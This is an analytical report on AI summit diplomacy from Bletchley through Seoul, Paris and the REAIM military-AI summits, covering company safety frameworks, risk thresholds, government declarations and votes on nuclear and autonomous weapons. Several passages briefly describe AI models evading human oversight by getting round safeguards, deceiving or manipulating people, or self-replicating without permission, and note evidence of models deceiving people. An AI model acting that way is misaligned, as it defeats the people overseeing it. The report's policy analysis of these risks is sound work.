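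The hosts invited China only to the ministers' session, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussion on AI safety, but their government did not endorse the ministers' statement. The UK government did not explain why in its press release and said it looked forward to continued engagement. Some Chinese companies did sign the safety commitments. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was among the first 16 to sign, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

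The Seoul AI Business Pledge, made at a side event, is easy to confuse with these safety commitments. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 14 companies made the pledge, promising to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone can benefit from AI. Eight of them had also signed the safety commitments.

### A wider subject

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in his opening speech that the summit would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They wanted to close digital divides, protect democratic values and human rights, promote linguistic and gender diversity, and make AI environmentally sustainable. They referred to a "broad range of risks" but did not name any.

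The ministers' statement followed the same plan, with six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. It also covered AI's use of energy and other resources, which the Bletchley Declaration had left out, and encouraged companies to use low-power chips. This reflected South Korea's interests, since it is a major chipmaker and its science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, promised to share its successes with such chips.

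The campaigners who had criticised Bletchley gained little from the wider scope, because most of the new material concerned sharing AI's benefits. Neither government text mentions bias or discrimination, although the Bletchley signatories had named bias. The ministers' statement mentions workers mainly as people who need new skills.

Sceptics had the opposite complaint, that extra topics would dilute the focus on safety that had set the first summit apart from many other diplomatic initiatives on AI. CSIS thought this criticism had "some merit". But the leaders continued the safety work. They attached the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to their declaration, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own safety institutes.

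### Severe risks and thresholds

The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which are usually grouped with these as CBRN. According to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they gave equal standing to a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight. They said a model might do this by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. Six months earlier, governments had agreed only on the phrase "unintended issues of control".

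Ministers said they planned to identify thresholds for severe risk. A risk threshold is a point, set in advance, at which a danger becomes unacceptable unless the developer adds safeguards. The companies' commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allow a company to define thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by the model's safeguards and the setting in which it is used. Whatever the method, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

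A useful threshold needs both a measurable trigger and a response that the company has fixed beforehand. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself has both, and is one of the few that include a number. OpenAI reaches it if it achieves a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of 20), and sustains that pace for several months. The company classes this threshold as critical and has committed to halt further development when a model reaches a critical threshold.

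The ministers promised less than the publicity suggested. In their statement, they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society on risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They did not say who would write the proposals or how governments would adopt them. The UK government's press release described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported the news in similar terms.

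### The argument over specific wording

Specific wording is useful mainly because people can test for the risks it names. An evaluator can give a model tasks from weapons development and record how much it helps. No comparable test exists for whether AI is "human-centric", a term from the leaders' declaration. Naming risks also let ministers refer to existing law, and they cited the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

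Specific promises also make failure and retreat visible in a way that a general promise to be responsible does not. Reviewers could assess in detail what companies did after Seoul only because the companies had promised a particular document by a particular date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review by the non-profit organisation SaferAI, reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

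However, a list of risks can date quickly. The ministers did not name cyberattacks in May 2024, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks for them without human guidance. The companies' commitments have dated less because they refer to "severe risks" without listing them, and most published frameworks do cover cyberattacks. But without a list, Cohere, a Canadian developer, could exclude radiological and nuclear risks. It also excluded the risk of models replicating themselves, which ministers had called severe the day after Cohere signed the commitments.

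Specific wording also favours harms that are easy to measure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its benchmarks probably understate present harm because they miss damage to education, the erosion of independent thinking and the concentration of power, which are hard to quantify or trace to one company. One member of its panel called the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and out of touch with real risks, including deaths. A drafter who includes only risks with clear thresholds will tend to leave such harms out. But vague wording would not necessarily help the people harmed, since the leaders' general text did not mention bias either.

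A specific text may also plausibly win fewer endorsements, because each named risk gives a government something to object to. Seoul provides only weak evidence for this. China signed at Bletchley and did not sign the ministers' more specific statement at Seoul, but its reasons are unknown. The 25 other Bletchley signatories that accepted the new wording probably did so partly because its verbs were cautious. The most general government text had the fewest signatories because its hosts had invited the fewest leaders.

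Some of the risks the ministers named were harder to test for than others. Companies could build on existing evaluations for chemical and biological weapons, but the ministers asked for more empirical data on the evasion of human oversight. Google DeepMind later called its thresholds for misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

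### What the companies published

The signatory companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also agreed to assess their models, set risk thresholds, explain how they would stay within them, and report publicly on what they had done. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

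There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to allow testing of their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

On 19 February, a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' promises, concluded that most of the original 16 companies had missed at least part of what they had promised for the summit. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that fell short. A company had to meet every component of the promise to pass, so Meta fell short even though it had published a framework.

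By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the position of each company:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Partly relevant documents:** IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.
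- **Nothing published:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. Some companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates did not publish one either. Mistral and Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

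Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods.

The companies did particularly poorly on thresholds. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker would count as meaningful. No company defined the risk it would accept by combining a harm's severity with its likelihood. OpenAI, for example, describes severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state how likely such harm would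 have to be before it became unacceptable. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to bypass them succeed less than 1% of the time.

These low scores should be read with care. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, so a company with good private practices and a thin document would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A company could also score well without following its framework, which may matter more because outsiders often cannot tell. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) therefore argues for independent checks, which Anthropic and G42 had already agreed to commission.

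By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic had already reasoned in an earlier policy that if a rival had built equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This may be true of one company's decision, but if every developer reasons this way, they can all lower their standards together.

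The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competitors' behaviour. Companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why, so revising a framework does not automatically breach the commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its panellists share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. That may explain a low grade, but Mistral had still promised to publish a framework. Whatever readers think of the grades, they can also check the changes to the pause pledges in the published texts.

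The commitments have nevertheless had some legal effect. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give regulators one. The Seoul promise helped establish the kind of document these rules depend on, although some companies had published frameworks before the summit.

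### The thresholds governments did not set

The governments never agreed on the common thresholds that their ministers had hoped to propose before the Paris summit. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had suggested in *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* that countries start modestly, by first agreeing that international thresholds were needed and then adopting interim ones.

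France organised its summit around other subjects. The programme did not include a follow-up session on the companies' frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. One expert quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the Paris declaration "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The New Delhi declaration a year later did not set thresholds either. Each company therefore still decides for itself which risks are intolerable, and can revise that decision when its competitors move ahead.

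## Paris, February 2025: a wider agenda that the United States and Britain refused

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was far larger than the Bletchley summit, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. RUSI noted that France presented the meeting as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences. Sixty-one countries signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The signatories included China, which had not endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul.

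### Six priorities and few commitments

The Paris statement is about 800 words, compared with 1,100 for the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories list six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, a good effect on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. They then describe what they are doing about these priorities. The table gives the approximate length of each passage and the most concrete step in it, based on the copy the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February.

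| Subject | Words | Most definite step |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI and access | 85 | A platform and incubator, already launched by its founding members |
| Energy and environment | 65 | An observatory on AI's energy impact, with the International Energy Agency |
| Work | 50 | A network of observatories on AI and the job market |
| Global governance | 115 | A renewed commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI |
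| Trust and safety | 70 | Continued work on "information integrity" and transparency |
| Market concentration | One phrase | None |

The public-interest platform is meant to support projects in data, computing power, audits, training and finance, and so narrow the gap between countries that have these resources and countries that don't. The signatories add that they discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", although ministers in Seoul had already included energy use in their statement. The observatories would collect information, but nobody committed to limit or publish data centres' electricity use, or to protect workers replaced by software.

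In the passage on safety, the signatories mostly "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or frontier AI, and they refer to security only in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". They also omit bias and privacy, two present harms that the Bletchley signatories had named, though they add consumer protection, gender equality and intellectual property to a list of questions for "global reflection".

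### What changed after the leak

Critics had the text before the summit began. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft dated 30 January, and Business Recorder reported that Reuters journalists had seen a draft from the same day. The final version is almost identical.

One sentence on governance did change between versions. In the leaked draft, governments "take notes" of discussions in other international forums. In the EU's copy of 7 February, they "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This refers to a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, explains that the group spent seven months charting who governs what. The final text returned to the leaked sentence. The EU's copy also has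 the footnote on civil uses of AI, which is missing from the leaked draft.

The complaints about safety came out with the leak, in the week before the summit, and France left that passage as it was.

### The American complaint: regulation and the text's priorities

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the leaders on the second day that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's best and that the United States would be other countries' preferred partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that American AI had to stay free of "ideological bias" and censorship, and that it would create jobs rather than replace people.

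Most of his examples were European laws. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police opinions that a government regards as misinformation, and that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, cost smaller firms endless legal fees. He also argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

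Supporters welcomed this as a rejection of precautionary regulation, meaning rules that restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* makes that case. It is a serious argument about EU law but has little to do with the Paris statement, whose signatories had not agreed to regulate anything. Like the signatories, Vance wanted AI to create jobs and small firms to compete with large ones. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a co-organiser of the open letter before Bletchley, called competition and workers' voice "the very things regulation is needed for" in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

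The US government did not immediately explain why it had not signed, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. Its reasons are therefore known mainly from anonymous sources. Politico reported that the words "sustainable" and "inclusive" were the obstacle, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*. In a Financial Times report reproduced in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who was at the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off.

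These accounts are compatible. The Trump administration had already left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and a French commentary in Worldcrunch concluded that the problem was "the worldview" and not the language. If so, France could not have persuaded the United States to sign by making small changes to the wording.

### Did Washington ask for subjects to be left out?

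On the first day of the summit, the London Times reported that the United States had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who was in Paris, describes the report in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a European Policy Centre commentary, lists the same three objections without giving a source, so it may be repeating the Times.

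The text fits only part of this account. The signatories promise to make AI sustainable, mention "AI and environment", and cite the UN General Assembly and its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. If Washington asked France to remove these subjects, France kept them, which would help explain the refusal. Reports of American unease about sustainability and multilateralism give this part of the account some support.

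The claim about existential risk is weaker, because the subject's omission is poor evidence of American pressure. It was already missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office. An American request could have arrived before then, but the organisers had their own reason to leave the subject out. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

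### The British complaint: governance and national security

A British government spokesperson explained the refusal on the day, saying the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it, and too little on "harder questions around national security", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) used almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

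Both criticisms have a basis in the text. The signatories acknowledge nine existing bodies and initiatives and promise to align their work, but do not say which body should do what. They also do not mention national security, whereas Britain had included weapons and cyberattacks in the aims of its own summit.

Other British explanations were vaguer. The minister responsible for AI said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). A government source told reporters that Britain had been unable to amend some of the language, PYMNTS reported. One person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", though the declaration imposes no restrictions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government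 disagreed with.

Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied any link, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining to sign if the Americans declined. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it left room to work with American partners. It also asked how environmental responsibility could be balanced with the industry's growing need for energy.

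The British government itself probably did not object to the declaration's coverage of the environment, since it signed the sustainability agreement. Its security objection is more credible, but governments often sign declarations they find incomplete. The American refusal probably made it easier for Britain not to sign this one.

### The complaint that Paris abandoned Bletchley's risks

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said the statement "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" reached at Bletchley on smarter-than-human AI. Knott, an attendee from Victoria University of Wellington, quotes him in the slides *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. Tegmark overstated what governments had agreed in 2023, since the Bletchley signatories wrote about frontier models and did not mention machines smarter than people. But he was right that the risks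 they did name were missing from the Paris statement. The Paris signatories did not take up the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul, or mention the first full International AI Safety Report, published about a week earlier.

His institute urged countries not to sign. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objected that the draft contained nothing about the security risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI governance expert who spoke to Transformer anonymously wanted governments to declare that they intended to prepare for the possibility of AGI arriving within a few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

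The summit's programme also drew criticism. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that organisations presented work on emerging security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris because the official summit had no place for it. At a workshop of national safety institutes, speakers said companies should have presented their safety processes for outsiders to criticise.

People concerned with present harms were divided. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from existential threats towards sustainability, human rights, inclusion and work. Others were more concerned that these new subjects came with no duties. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained that there were "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms". Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called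 the energy observatory an "important step forward" but wanted stronger action on systemic risks and "group-based harms".

France could not have satisfied everyone who objected. A paragraph on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have answered much of Tegmark's complaint and part of Britain's, but not the United States' objections, because Vance had come to turn the discussion away from safety. Deleting "inclusive" and the references to the UN might have pleased the United States but disappointed countries that had come to Paris for those subjects.

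### The hosts' case for energy and work

The hosts thought talk of extinction was overdone. Bouverot said there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted the summit to convey optimism. Governments can already gather evidence on energy and work, for example by reading a data centre's electricity meter, but nobody can measure the probability that a future system will escape human control.

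These subjects also concern more countries, because only a few have a frontier developer to supervise but all have workers and an electricity supply. At an event in Paris on AI in the Asia-Pacific, a speaker from the Pacific Community, a regional organisation, said that AI's effects on the climate were already real for its members and that they needed data infrastructure before AI. More than 100 civil-society organisations had pressed the summit on the environment. Their demands, in Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*, included phasing out fossil fuels and keeping computing "within limits".

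The case for an established harm is stronger for energy use than for job losses. Economists find it hard to separate AI's effect on employment from other influences on hiring, and a year after Paris the International AI Safety Report still found no overall effect. That uncertainty is a good reason to set up observatories, but it gives little support for calling job losses an established harm. Outsiders can measure energy use only if companies release the figures. Kate Crawford, a researcher on AI's social and environmental costs, argued at a side conference that regulators should require a full account of energy sources, emissions and product lifecycles. She also warned that more efficient models may not reduce consumption, because cheaper use leads to more use, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The signatories promised to showcase "energy-friendly AI innovation" but did not ask companies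 for the data needed to check whether it saved energy.

France also had a commercial interest in AI. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and he promoted the country's nuclear power as a source of electricity for the industry.

Bouverot's claim of "no evidence" was too strong even in February 2025. Transformer pointed out that researchers already had experimental evidence of models deceiving people. Scepticism about extinction is no reason to leave out cyberattacks or weapons, since the participants at Bletchley had concluded that existing models already made some attacks easier. France later changed its emphasis and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

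### Do environment and labour belong in a summit declaration?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, argues instead for a narrow agenda. The UN, the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI were already working on AI's wider effects on society and on sharing its benefits. Bletchley complemented their work by addressing extreme risks from the most capable models, which those bodies had largely neglected. He thinks a summit that tries to cover everything will confuse issues that people understand better separately, set their advocates against one another, and produce weak results on all of them. A narrow security process would also need fewer rules across society, so the United States should find it easier to accept.

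The Paris signatories did not try to replace other forums, so the existence of those forums is a weaker objection than it looks. The signatories welcomed an energy observatory with an existing agency and supported a dialogue and a panel at the UN. A declaration can be useful if it gives an existing body a new task and the money to carry it out. The Paris statement provided the task for energy but no budget.

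Governments can also use the existence of other forums as an excuse to drop any subject. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on UN bodies and the Global Partnership on AI. Ending the summits would also have removed the main meeting on frontier risks.

The Paris statement had room for safety as well as energy and work. It was about 300 words shorter than the Bletchley Declaration, so France could have added a full paragraph on severe risks without cutting anything. It is more plausible that the other topics competed with safety for leaders' time, but Bouverot's remarks suggest that the organisers would have given severe risks little attention whatever else was on the programme.

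Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about American support is harder to assess. Environmental language probably made the statement less acceptable to Washington, but Vance also rejected safety as a subject, so a short text on frontier risks might also have failed in February 2025. His speech was more compatible with a text about hostile states, since he promised to block authoritarian regimes' efforts to use stolen AI for military and intelligence purposes, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. But China would have been unlikely to sign a declaration based on that promise.

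Separate texts can avoid some of these problems. Britain signed the sustainability agreement but refused the main statement, so governments could cooperate on energy without settling their differences over the UN or national security. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought the summit's new institutions mattered far more than its communiqué. He singled out Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, and a coalition on sustainable AI. On this view, environment and labour belong at a summit, but their place in the declaration is secondary. A country outside the smaller coalitions may disagree, because the declaration is the only document that includes its priorities alongside everyone else's.

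### Market concentration

The signatories mention market concentration, in which a few companies control most of a market, once, as something to avoid while "making innovation in AI thrive". At a side conference in Paris, the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that a single company is likely to dominate if AI advances fast. Marcus worried about governments and the public "paying extortionate rent to a few large companies for a generation". Market concentration connects present harms with future ones, since a company that controls the leading models can both raise prices and resist supervision.

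Vance also claimed to want competition and promised a "level playing field" for large and small developers, which he expected lighter regulation to achieve. The French approach relied more on public money, shared data and open models. Open models reduce dependence on large companies but are difficult to withdraw if they turn out to be dangerous. The signatories had not agreed on a remedy, so they could endorse the goal without committing to much. They did not mention mergers, access to computing power, or any other matter on which a competition authority could act.

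### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

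This narrowed the remit that Sunak had announced in 2023, which had included bias and misinformation. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had never given bias much attention, despite what Sunak had promised.

Loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that Britain must not ignore these risks. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they came from.

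Kyle assigned work on bias to his own department, which ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge and was developing methods for checking AI systems. But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address these harms, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Computer Weekly reported that an internal analysis by Britain's welfare ministry had found that age, disability, marital status and nationality influenced which benefit claims its software selected for fraud investigation. An institute that tests frontier models might never have examined such software, but after the change it no longer focused on bias in frontier models either.

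Fortune (2025) said Kyle's talk of "unleashing" AI echoed Vance, and the decision to drop bias and freedom of speech suited an American administration that disliked both subjects. The institute's new name also matched Britain's objection to the Paris statement. Within a week, the government had refused to sign the declaration, saying it neglected national security, and had rebuilt its institute around that subject. This makes its stated reason more believable, though it may still have wanted to please Washington.

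## Military uses of AI: a security question kept to separate summits

Britain complained that the Paris statement neglected national security, but its own summit at Bletchley had also avoided military AI, an obvious security subject. The Bletchley declaration covers misuse and loss of control but does not mention armies. The Seoul ministers' statement addresses the risk of AI helping "non-state actors" with chemical and biological weapons, but not states' own weapons programmes. A footnote added to France's draft for Paris limited the text to civil uses. Governments discuss military AI mainly in United Nations (UN) disarmament bodies and at a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began almost nine months before Bletchley.

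### Why hosts leave armed forces out

The Paris footnote gives only the practice of earlier summits as its reason, so the motives have to be inferred from how governments treat the subject elsewhere. Governments guard their control of defence closely. For the EU the limit is partly legal, because the Commission negotiates summit declarations for the whole Union but the treaties leave national security to each member state. The footnote first appeared in the EU's copy of the text, so the EU may have asked for it, although another government could have.

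Some of the largest military powers also resist open discussion. The United States stayed away from the UN's first meeting on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that Russia attended but was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. Speakers at the meeting described the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used a few months earlier to help identify targets in Iran. A government that has just gained an advantage from such a system has little reason to accept limits on it.

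Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) explains that many major military states prefer forums that decide by consensus, because any one of them can block a result. They can't veto a summit declaration, but a host that adds a passage on military uses of AI risks losing the signatures that matter most.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits and has co-sponsored them with South Korea. None of the summits' three texts is binding. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

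| Summit | Text | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 80 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | Just over 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Sources differ slightly on how many states endorsed the 2023 summit outcome at The Hague. Courthouse News reported 60, with 20 other states attending but not joining, while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57. Dawn's later report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, omits China from the 2023 endorsers, but news reports from the time include it.

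In the 25 points that REAIM (2023) published at The Hague, the signatories admitted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will lead to, and said they would work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. They also warned that a state may fall behind militarily if it adopts AI too late, but may cause unintended harm if it adopts AI before sufficient testing. Critics complained that the signatories had not dealt with AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The United States presented its own framework at the summit and China recommended working through the UN, but both could sign the REAIM text because it required almost nothing of them.

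The Seoul text, from REAIM (2024), was more specific. The signatories named the uses that deserved most attention, including AI-enabled weapons and systems that advise commanders in combat, and warned of an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. They encouraged legal reviews, added a clause on nuclear weapons, and reassured defence ministries that responsible use would "not hamper" research and innovation. The United States endorsed this version but China did not, although Lee reported in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* that both had sent government representatives.

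By the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, the sponsors wanted to put principles into practice. The summit's declaration invites states to test each system for defined uses, keep audit trails, train personnel before a system enters service, and set out clear chains of command. It is also the first of the three summit texts to mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which it describes as advances that might outpace testing methods. Only 35 states signed at the summit, but the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons.

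*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, links the loss of support to worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe, including the dispute over Greenland. It rejects the theory that a rival UN process drew states away, since the Netherlands and South Korea had also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

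Despite its absence, China voted for the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, attended the Geneva meeting and supported a new UN process, as Just Security reports. The American position hardened more clearly. The United States voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but against the one in 2025, when its delegation objected that the UN was moving towards global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

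### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Seoul, governments called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers what happens before a leader decides, such as the analysis of radar data, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order. A promise about the decision alone would be weaker, because a president could still freely choose to launch on the basis of a false warning from an AI system.

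Three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, had written this formula into a joint paper in August 2022 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Seoul summit's achievement was to get about 60 governments to endorse the same standard.

China did not endorse the Seoul text, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, it joined the United States in affirming a narrower point, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which the UN General Assembly quotes in a 2025 resolution. China may therefore have objected to the broader wording in Seoul, but it could have had other objections to the text.

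In the same UN resolution, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons, and warned that flawed AI outputs could lead to accidental use. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those against. According to RSIS, no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain and France opposed a demand close to their own stated policy. One likely reason is that a government can interpret its own promise, whereas a demand from the Assembly invites others to judge whether it has complied.

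The A Coruña text has no nuclear clause. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. This explains why governments ignored a recommendation from REAIM's own expert commission for a legally binding agreement. It explains less convincingly why the voluntary clause was dropped, since that clause restated a promise three nuclear-armed states had already made.

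### Autonomous weapons and the use of force

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The REAIM texts do not prohibit such weapons, and their wording on human control has not grown steadily stronger. In Seoul, governments called for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". In A Coruña, they wrote that AI systems that support decisions should not replace human judgement, and that how much humans should be involved depends on factors such as the operational context and fatigue. They did not set a minimum level of involvement, such as giving an officer enough time to check a target.

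Talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In November 2026 seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the others to start negotiating them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was sufficient.

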